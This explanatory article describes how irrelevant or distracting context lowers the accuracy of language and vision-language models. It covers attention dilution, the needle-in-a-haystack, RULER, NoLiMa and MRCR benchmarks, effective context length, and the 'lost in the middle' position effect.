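# Why Multimodal AI Models Are Confused by Irrelevant Context, and What This Says About Their Reliability

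## What is irrelevant context, and how does a model take in a long input?

Irrelevant context is material in an AI model's input that the model does not need to answer the question. Language models often answer worse when such material surrounds the part that matters, and so do vision-language models, which take images or video frames together with text and answer in text. The effect appears even in very short inputs. A language model given the words "The capital of Germany is" will normally continue with "Berlin". In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that adding the sentence "Computers are useful." before those words lowers the model's score for "Berlin", even though the sentence is unrelated to Germany and suggests no other city.

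"Berlin" can lose some of its lead and still have the highest score, and on a question this easy it probably will. The loss matters more when the right answer has a smaller lead, or when the irrelevant material is hundreds of pages long instead of three words.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads. A common word is usually one token. Rarer words are split into pieces such as "ing", and punctuation marks can be tokens too. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) splits "The capital of Germany is" into five tokens. Given this text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability is highest for "Berlin", much smaller for "Bonn", and smaller still for "Paris". The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. To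 write a longer answer, it adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, the window must hold the model's response as well as everything the model is responding to. The model's training text does not count towards it.

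An image goes through a few more steps than text before it reaches the language model. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A connecting network then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text, often merging neighbouring ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this arrangement for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which each 2×2 block of visual features becomes one token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL models, the patch vectors then join the language model's input "like the embedding of any other token" (an embedding is the vector that represents a token). An unneeded photograph therefore lengthens the input much as an unneeded paragraph does.

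How much an image lengthens the input depends on the model. Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896×896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Commercial models use more tokens. Claude models use patches of 28×28 pixels, and a 1000×1000 image takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Vision*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI divides a 1024×1024 image into 1,024 patches of 32×32 pixels and bills 1,229 tokens for them.

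Video reaches the model as a series of still images. Molmo2, an open vision-language model, takes at most 128 frames from a video, or 384 in its long-context training. If a video is too long for that limit, the software spaces the frames evenly across it. Text timestamps go between the frames, and any subtitles follow as ordinary text (*Molmo2*, 2026). At 384 frames, a two-hour film is reduced to about one frame every 19 seconds. If the model is wrong about something that happened between two frames, the mistake isn't due to distraction, because the model never received those images.

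### How attention weighs the input

Once words and patches stand in one sequence, the model has to combine them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design on which current language models build, and with it this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The tables Q, K and V collect these vectors. In the Germany question, the model has to predict "Berlin" from the last token, "is". It multiplies the query of "is" with the key of each token in range, number by number, and adds up the products to get a match score, which is high when the query and key point the same way. QKᵀ is the table of all these scores. Scores tend to grow with d, the number of entries in a key vector, and very large scores would leave training with almost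 no signal to learn from, so the model divides the scores by √d. The softmax function then turns them into weights that add up to one. Multiplying the weights by V gives the output, an average of the value vectors in which tokens with higher weights count more.

The original model stacked several attention layers. Each layer ran eight of these computations, or heads, in parallel so that different heads could weight different tokens. When the model generated text, each position could use earlier positions but not later ones. Language models keep that rule, so every token of a question can use a sentence placed before the question.

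The softmax step explains why unneeded tokens always receive some weight. As *π-Attention* (2025) writes it out, the weight on token j is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where s is the match score and the sum runs over all tokens in range. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so a very poor match gets a very small weight and never none. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares this to a budget of exactly one that each head has to spend even when nothing in the input is useful to it. Much of the surplus lands on the first token. The same paper cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7 percent of its attention there, averaged over all layers.

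Each new token also adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, which lowers the weight of every token already present. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weights approach an even spread as the input grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) sets out this process, called attention dilution, building on earlier proofs by Barbero and colleagues.

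Suppose, as a simplified case, that one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others, which tie. It receives about 60 percent of the weight among 100 tokens, but only about 1.5 percent among 10,000. To hold half the weight, its lead has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, from about 4.6 points for 100 tokens to 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. That growth is slow, and a trained model may well produce the larger lead, so the formula alone does not prove that long inputs must cause errors.

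Not every model applies softmax to the whole input. Some layers use sliding-window attention, and *Screening Is Enough* (2026) notes that this restricts which tokens a layer can weight. Vasylenko and colleagues study a replacement for softmax that gives exactly zero weight to tokens whose scores fall below a threshold.

### Five kinds of context

"Irrelevant" is a loose word, and researchers have had to split it up. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, show why with the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of". Engineers who build search systems usually call a text irrelevant if it lacks the information needed for the answer. By that test "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia" and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" are all equally irrelevant, though nobody would expect them to affect the answer in the same way. Kukreja and colleagues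 use a division into five kinds that has become standard in this literature:

| Kind of context | What it contains | Example before "The capital of Germany is" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | The correct answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." |
| Counterfactual | A competing, false answer to the same question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
| Related | The same type of fact about something else | "The capital of France is Paris." |
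| Irrelevant | A coherent statement with no shared subject, relation or topic | "Computers are useful." |
| Random | An arbitrary token or short string | "Calculator." |

Related context can help even though it does not contain the answer. When Niu and colleagues gave the model Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence about Russia's main language before the prompt, the top continuations became "Spanish" and words close to it. The added sentence showed which sense of "language" was intended.

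In this text, a distractor is any material in the input that is not needed to answer the question. A hard negative is a distractor that is on the same topic as the question but does not contain the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about the colour of Napoléon's horse, paired with a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. They call such passages "distracting documents", so "distracting" has a narrower meaning in their results than "distractor" has here. The meaning of "random" also varies between papers. Cuconasu and colleagues use it for whole passages drawn at random from Wikipedia, while Niu and colleagues use it for a single token, so their findings about "random context" are about different things.

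In tests of long inputs, the needle is the one relevant item and the haystack is the irrelevant material around it. Test makers can make the haystack any length. In two of the tasks that *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) uses to compare models, the input consists of the passages that hold the answer plus distractor passages from the same dataset, and the length setting controls how many distractors are included.

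### The paired comparison

Nearly all the evidence on distraction comes from one experimental design. The experimenter asks a model the same question with and without the extra material, scores both responses against the same answer, and records the difference. The question has to be the same because questions vary greatly in difficulty. If the experimenter used different questions with and without the extra material, a difference in scores could come from the difficulty of the questions.

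Where researchers have access to a model's probabilities, they can score each pair very finely. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the change for a token w as

Δ log π(w | c, q) = log π(w | c, q) − log π(w | q)

where π is the model's probability for w as the next token, q is the question and c the added context. A positive value means that the context made w more likely. Niu and colleagues tracked two tokens per pair. After "On the inside, bananas are white", they asked for the colour of mangoes on the inside and recorded both the correct token, "orange", and the distracting one, "white". They then used paired t-tests, which check whether the average difference within pairs could plausibly be chance. Kukreja and colleagues record the logit of the correct answer next to its probability, since the two can come apart: the probability of "Berlin" falls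 whenever a rival's logit rises, even if the logit of "Berlin" has not moved.

Most tests of long inputs use a coarser measure and check only whether the final answer is right. Cuconasu and colleagues, for instance, count a response as correct if it contains one of the accepted answers. Checking the final answer is closer to what a user cares about, but it misses any loss too small to change the answer, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected.

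The choice of filler or distractor can distort either measure. A paragraph picked at random from Wikipedia may mention the answer, so Kukreja and colleagues excluded paragraphs that contained the answer, the subject of the question or words close in meaning to the answer. Some experiments choose, as the distractor for each question, the sentence that did the most damage. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced that rule with a random choice or with one fixed sentence for all questions, the same pattern appeared inside the network, but the size of the damage changed. A figure based on the most damaging sentences therefore overstates the effect of an average irrelevant sentence.

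### Why inputs are long in practice

In practice, a model usually receives other material along with a question. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds the passages most similar to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Cuconasu and colleagues, for example, searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. A passage can be similar to the question without containing the answer, so hard negatives are a normal by-product of this kind of search.

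Agents are models that work through a task in steps and call tools such as a browser or a code editor. They build up long inputs by themselves. Anthropic notes that in agent workflows each request resends the full conversation history, including any screenshots from earlier steps. Unless the developer's software trims or summarises that history, a fruitless search at step 3 is still in the input at step 50.

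Current models can take in very long inputs. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for chats with Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The same page equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. At that rate, a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages, and a single 1000×1000 photograph uses as many tokens as about three pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input may take up at most 922,000. Some older models had larger nominal windows. The ten that Mai and Attia compared ranged from 300,000 to 10 million tokens.

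These figures measure how much input a model accepts. Mai and Attia warn that a model can accept a long input without using it well, and the companies that sell long context windows do not claim otherwise. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, and calls this decline by its common name, context rot.

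## What do needle-in-a-haystack tests measure?

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt published in 2023, is the best-known test of whether a model can use a long input. It measures whether the model can find a single sentence in a long text. Later tests keep the same set-up but make the sentence harder to find, or require the model to do something with what it finds. A model can pass one of these tests with an input of 128,000 tokens and fail another with an input of 4,000.

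### Kamradt's original test

Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as his haystack. He cut the essays to a chosen length and inserted one sentence, which said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He gave the model the whole text and asked it what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. He repeated this with texts of different lengths and with the sentence at different depths, from the beginning of the text to the end, which produced a grid with a score for every combination of length and depth. Depth matters because a model may find a sentence near the end of a text but miss the same sentence in the middle.

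The task is easier than it looks because the question repeats much of the needle's wording. A model can match "San Francisco" in the question with "San Francisco" in the needle with very little understanding of either sentence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) argues that models exploit such literal matches in Kamradt's test and many of its successors. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle stands out because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that a one-sentence needle can hold only very simple evidence.

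By April 2024 the needle-in-a-haystack test no longer separated strong models from weak ones. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models and found nearly perfect scores on it, even for models that did badly on every other task in the study.

### More needles, and more to do with them

RULER has 13 tasks, and software generates most of the material. The basic needle is a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the model has to return the number. In a harder version, the text also contains magic numbers for other keywords, which act as distractors. In the hardest version, the haystack consists entirely of such needles. Other versions require the model to return several numbers.

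Some RULER tasks require more than retrieval. In variable tracking, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through filler text, and the model has to list every variable that holds 12345. In the aggregation tasks, the model has to name the most frequent words in a long list, so it can't find the answer in any one part of the input. The question-answering tasks surround the answer with distractor passages, as HELM Long Context does.

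Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the errors of Yi-34B, an open model with a window of 200,000 tokens. It was almost perfect on the plain needle test. At 256,000 tokens, its score fell by about 40 points when the whole haystack consisted of needles, and it often returned a number that appeared near the right one in the text. Asking for eight numbers instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. In one aggregation task, more than 80 percent of its output at 128,000 tokens was a string copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. In question answering, its accuracy fell towards the level it reached with no passages. Only some of these errors are failures to find something, since the model had stopped doing the task when it copied the worked example.

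BABILong, which Kuratov and colleagues published in 2024, scatters the sentences of a very short story through the text of books. The model has to combine them, for instance to work out where a character is after several moves. Modarressi and colleagues point out that models find its counting task hard even without any filler, so a low score on that task at 100,000 tokens can't show that length is the problem unless it is compared with the score on the story alone.

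### Questions that share no words with the needle

Modarressi and colleagues designed NoLiMa to remove literal matches between the question and the needle. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The word "Dresden" doesn't appear in the needle, so to answer "Yuki", the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

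Modarressi and colleagues tested 12 models, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 scored less than half as high. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, and it still fell from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. The task became much easier when they restored the words shared by the question and the relevant text, which is good evidence that the missing match, and not just the length of the text, caused the decline. Their explanation is that attention has more trouble picking out the relevant tokens in a long text without matching words in the question to guide it.

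Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better, though their scores also fall as the text gets longer. The results page for Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* reports scores on the ten hardest pairs of question and needle. OpenAI's o3 fell from 100 percent on short texts to 58.5 percent at 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1 to 58.6 percent. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its score from 55.5 to 73.0 percent at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9 to 10.1 percent at 32,000. Reasoning can link an opera house to a city, but it helps less if the model fails to retrieve the sentence about the opera house.

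All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports the newest NoLiMa results, which are for small models. Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B drops from 30.6 to 4.0 percent. These results show that small models still fail this test badly, but they provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

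### Effective context length

Researchers often summarize a series of scores as an effective context length, the longest input at which a model still scores above a stated threshold. RULER and NoLiMa set the threshold differently.

RULER (Hsieh et al.) uses the same threshold for every model, 85.6 percent, which is the average score of the older model Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al.) sets a separate threshold for each model, at 85 percent of that model's own score on short texts. A model that scores 80 percent on short texts has therefore already failed by RULER's threshold, but passes by NoLiMa's until its score drops below 68 percent.

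The table applies both rules to the same RULER scores. For the last column, the base is each model's score at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Advertised window | Score at 4,000 tokens | Effective length, fixed threshold of 85.6% | Effective length, 85% of own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWM (7B) | 1 million | 82.3% | under 4,000 | 16,000 |
| GradientAI/Llama3 (70B) | 1 million | 95.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
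| Yi (34B) | 200,000 | 93.3% | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1 million | 94.7% | 64,000 | 128,000 or more |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6% | 64,000 | 64,000 |

The rule changes the result for four of the five models, and it quadruples the effective length of GradientAI's model. A fixed threshold is better for choosing a model, because the buyer needs to know whether it is good enough at a given length. Studying the effect of irrelevant text requires a paired comparison, so the right baseline is the model's own score on short text.

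A model's effective context length depends far more on the task than on the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro has an effective length of more than 128,000 tokens on RULER but only 2,000 on NoLiMa. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures are 64,000 on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa. GPT-4.1, which has a window of a million tokens, reaches 16,000 on NoLiMa according to Adobe Research, and would reach only 8,000 with RULER's threshold. An effective context length therefore means little without the name of the test.

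### Eight near-identical needles

For inputs of up to a million tokens, AI companies now most often quote the MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user requests many pieces of writing, making several of the requests in the same words. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of those pieces. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs".

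Suppose the user in such a conversation requested, in this order, a poem about tapirs, an essay about tapirs, another poem about tapirs, a poem about rivers and a last poem about tapirs, with dozens of other texts in between. If the final request is for the second poem about tapirs, the right answer is the text that followed the third of these requests. Three of the four texts about tapirs are poems, so the model has to identify which poem came second. If it returns the essay, it has counted texts about tapirs instead of poems. If it returns the last poem about tapirs, it has found the right kind of text but got the order wrong.

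Shared words therefore help much less here than in Kamradt's test, because the wrong poems match the request as closely as the right one does. In the eight-needle version, a model that finds all eight matching texts and then guesses will pick the right one 12.5 percent of the time.

OpenAI also released GraphWalks, in which the input is a long list of connections between the nodes of a network. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of task, in which the model is given a node and has to list either all nodes with a connection leading into it or the nodes reached from it in a set number of steps. With the connections A→B, A→D, B→C and D→E, two steps from A lead to C and E. The F1 score drops for both missing and wrong nodes. GraphWalks is only loosely a needle test because, although each connection is easy to read, the model can't know which ones it will need until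 it has followed others.

### Scores at a million tokens

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens in February 2024 and that Anthropic opened a window of that size for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Models with the same window scored very differently on the eight-needle test, MRCR v2. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 76 percent at a million tokens for Opus 4.6 and 18.5 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's score is not much better than picking one of the eight at random. The news site Aigazine reports 76.0 and 78.3 percent for Opus 4.6, from two different set-ups.

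The next Claude model did much worse. All Things How, a technology site, reports from Anthropic's system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) that Claude Opus 4.7's score fell to 32.2 percent, and from 91.9 to 59.2 percent at 256,000 tokens, although it improved on most coding and vision tests. CodingFleet, a site that compares models, calls the drop a deliberate trade-off for honesty. A model that declines to answer where its predecessor guessed would lose points here, but this explanation is second-hand and can't be confirmed from the scores.

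| Model, roughly in order of release | From 256,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% | Aigazine |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9–93.0% | 76.0–78.3% | Aigazine |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | All Things How |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | OpenAI |
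| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The columns mix slightly different measurements. OpenAI's figures are for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 512,000 to a million tokens, while the Claude and Gemini figures are for tests at 256,000 and a million tokens. A gap of two or three points between companies therefore isn't meaningful. The difference between 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 96.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September is far too large to be explained by these differences in input length.

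LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, a model with downloadable weights, at 83.5 percent. MRCR has versions with two, four and eight needles, so this score may not be comparable with others. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns blank when it published the Astra results. No comparable scores appear to be public for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

The commentator Simon Willison took the Astra scores as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long inputs. That seems fair for finding and telling apart near-identical texts. Whether it holds for other uses of long inputs depends on how closely the abilities they require correlate with this one.

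### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Huang and colleagues tested this on 26 models from before GPT-6. They measured seven abilities, including retrieval (with eight-needle MRCR), question answering, understanding code and learning from examples in the prompt. They tested each ability at up to eight input lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. They replaced RULER's aggregation tasks, which had become too easy for the leading models, with a newer test.

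To summarise the scores, they take the area under the curve of score against length:

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) · (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

where sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ, ℓ₀ is the shortest length and ℓₙ the longest. This is an average in which long inputs count more. The stretch from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up about half of it. A model that scores 90 up to 512,000 tokens and then collapses to 20 at a million gets about 72, and so does a model that scores 72 at every length. Huang and colleagues therefore also compute the average for lengths up to 128,000 only. The collapsing model scores 90 on that and the steady one 72, and the comparison exposes the collapse.

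When Huang and colleagues raised the maximum input length from 128,000 to a million tokens, the models' overall scores fell by 24.3 percent on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5 percent, and a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5 percent. The overall scores still include the shorter inputs, so the drop at a million tokens alone is larger. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost less than 25 percent. Huang and colleagues treat the link between reasoning and smaller losses as a correlation, because reasoning models also differ from the others in their training.

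Some of the steep falls occurred because the testing software cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists a window of 256,000 tokens for GPT-5.2, its main example of a model that drops sharply. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but at a million tokens, most of the input would never have reached the model. Its score for learning from examples stayed at 98, which is consistent with the cut, since a model can lose many examples and still have enough to learn from, but it can't retrieve a needle that was removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is better evidence of real decline, because its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7 even though CodingFleet lists its window as a million tokens.

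Hsieh and colleagues had seen a similar division in 2024. In a family of models trained on different input lengths, scores fell by a roughly constant amount each time the input doubled, up to the longest input used in training, and dropped abruptly beyond it. A sudden collapse therefore often means that the input has passed a technical limit, while gradual decline is more typical within that limit.

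The abilities also decline at different rates. In ATLAS, retrieval and question answering declined most, with several models losing more than 40 percent of their score on them, while code understanding declined less. Across the 26 models at 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation between retrieval and code understanding was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Scores on artificial tests of retrieval, aggregation and reasoning accounted for 61 percent of the variation in scores on the more realistic tasks. Kimi-K2.6, for example, ranked 18th on the artificial tests and 6th on the realistic ones. An MRCR score therefore gives some indication of how well a model will answer questions about long documents, but very little of how well it will understand a large codebase.

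### What breaks a model when the length stays the same

Lengthening the input is only one way to make these tests harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) keep the inputs to their artificial tasks at about 128,000 tokens and vary the problem. Each input is a list of random letter strings, and the model must find five neighbouring strings that meet a condition. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and three open models.

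Several of the models did well on the basic tasks, but their accuracy fell steeply as the tasks became harder. Conditions on pairs of words were harder than conditions on single words. A model can check whether a word contains certain letters by looking only at that word, but it has to compare each word with the next to find five in alphabetical order. Jain and Velingker suggest that models represent single words more reliably than relations between neighbours.

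They also changed the question without changing the answer. In one version the model had to find a sequence that met the condition, and in another it had to find all such sequences, although the list still contained exactly one. Most models were considerably less accurate on the second version, presumably because they had to rule out the rest of the list, but Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate.

Other versions add decoys, such as five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. These are distractors in the strict sense, and very good ones, since four of the five words could belong to a right answer in the same or nearby positions. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the decoys were grouped together or scattered through the list. The set-up may exaggerate the failures because it limited each answer to 16,000 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a list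 of 128,000.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) varies the number of steps between question and answer. Its inputs describe real scientific papers and the works they cite, and are built around papers published since April 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. The model has to say whether a chain of citations connects two papers. If paper A cites B, and C also cites B, then A and C are connected through B. Each paper is linked to several others, most of which do not lead to the target, whereas in RULER and BABILong each fact leads to one obvious next fact. To answer "no" correctly, the model has to check every link.

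Tran and Saparov tested eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. When the chain had 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, and mostly answered "no". Four of the eight models got every answer wrong when asked to count all the papers connected to a given one. More reasoning effort did not reliably help, and the kind of filler around the papers made no reliable difference. Tran and Saparov conclude that the models often stop searching too early, even though the input contains every fact they need.

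Input length mattered much less. In two of the models, accuracy did not decline significantly when filler lengthened the input from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, and both failed on long chains of citations even in inputs well within their context windows. The lack of a significant decline is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because a model already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose.

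## Do models still miss what lies in the middle?

In 2023, several leading language models answered questions better when the relevant text was at the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle". The gap between the best and worst positions is only a few points in the larger models of 2026 on the task that made the effect famous. The gap can still be very large when a model has to find its task among similar ones.

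### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. They gave the model each question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked highest among those without the answer. The researchers varied where the answer passage appeared in the list. For comparison, they also asked the questions with no passages and with only the answer passage.

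These are the scores with 20 passages:

| Model | No passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

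GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 percentage points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, which left it lower than with no passages at all. With 10 passages, accuracy fell about 16 points when the answer moved from first place to the middle. With 30 passages, the accuracy of a version with a larger context window fell from 73.4 to 50.5 percent.

Only GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with passages than without them. The other three models did better with them wherever the answer appeared. The scores of Claude-1.3 and MPT varied by less than five points with the answer's position, and LongChat did hardly better when the answer was at the end than when it was in the middle.

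A second task used no natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs made of random identifiers and had to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length, while the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent at its worst position among 300 pairs. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the list as well as after it, that model scored 100 percent. A key that appears only at the end can't affect how the model processes the pairs before it. The same change made little difference to the results with Wikipedia passages.

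Liu and colleagues also tested some simple explanations for the curve. To test whether the models expected search results in order of relevance, they put the distractors in random order and said so in the prompt, but the curve remained. Replacing the hard negatives with random passages raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied with the answer's position. MPT also showed the curve before it was trained to follow instructions.

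These results are now dated. Thirty passages came to about 4,400 tokens, less than half a percent of a million-token window. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, scored higher on a sample of 500 questions but still had the U-shaped curve. *HELMET* (2024), which placed needles at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found a different pattern. Models generally did best when the needle was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

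### The same test in 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the design with 20 passages and the same five positions. It tests eight models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 500 questions in each of four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. For each model, it reports the difference between the best and worst positions.

In English, this gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model (Qwen3-1.7B), 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Larger models generally had smaller gaps, with some exceptions in other languages. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Most of the models still had a U-shaped curve, but it was much shallower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

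A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500. The gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and even a model whose accuracy didn't depend on position would show a small gap by chance. GPT-5.2's result is therefore close to no effect.

However, the comparison with 2023 probably overstates the progress. Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues chose the passages that looked most relevant. The new test is easier in this respect, and nobody appears to have run these models on Liu and colleagues' distractors.

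Extended reasoning flattened the curves further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38 percent of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in 28 percent it cited passages but missed the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest.

Position can still matter a lot in other formats. In a separate multiple-choice test, Li and colleagues put the right answer under the same letter in every question, then compared accuracy across the four letters. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. These inputs are short, and most models did best when the right answer came first, so this bias differs from the one in long inputs.

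### When the task itself is in the middle

In all these tests, the question stays in one place and only the evidence moves. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the whole task in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placing a school mathematics problem either at the end of the input or in the middle, with filler on both sides. The filler was worked solutions to other problems, unanswered problems, or prose from Wikipedia and the news.

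The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle of about 64,000 tokens. The last four are the newer models, which Zhang and colleagues did not test with prose.

| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
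| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | – |

Position made little difference in prose, except for Qwen 2.5-7B and perhaps GLM-4.7-FlashX. Three of the four newer models also did well with worked solutions. All nine models did worse in the middle of unanswered problems, and some of the newer ones lost at least half their accuracy.

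In the five older models, 76 percent of the errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent at the end. This suggests that the models often missed the problem in the middle because they solved the wrong one. Among unanswered problems, the one they solved instead was rarely the last in the input, so they weren't simply answering whatever came just before their turn.

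Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due more to interference from similar questions than to position. The two are hard to separate, because similar filler did little harm when the right problem came last. In inputs of 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within four points of their normal score. The copy made the problem more recent but also more prominent, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right either.

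The experiment also used only 50 problems per condition, which leaves a margin of error of up to 14 points on each score. It never put the problem at the start, so the results could fit either a U-shaped curve or simply an advantage for problems at the end. On multiple-choice science questions, all nine models again did worse when the question was in the middle, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

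*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that position biases in reasoning largely come from retrieval. The wrong-problem errors fit this account if picking out the right task counts as retrieval.

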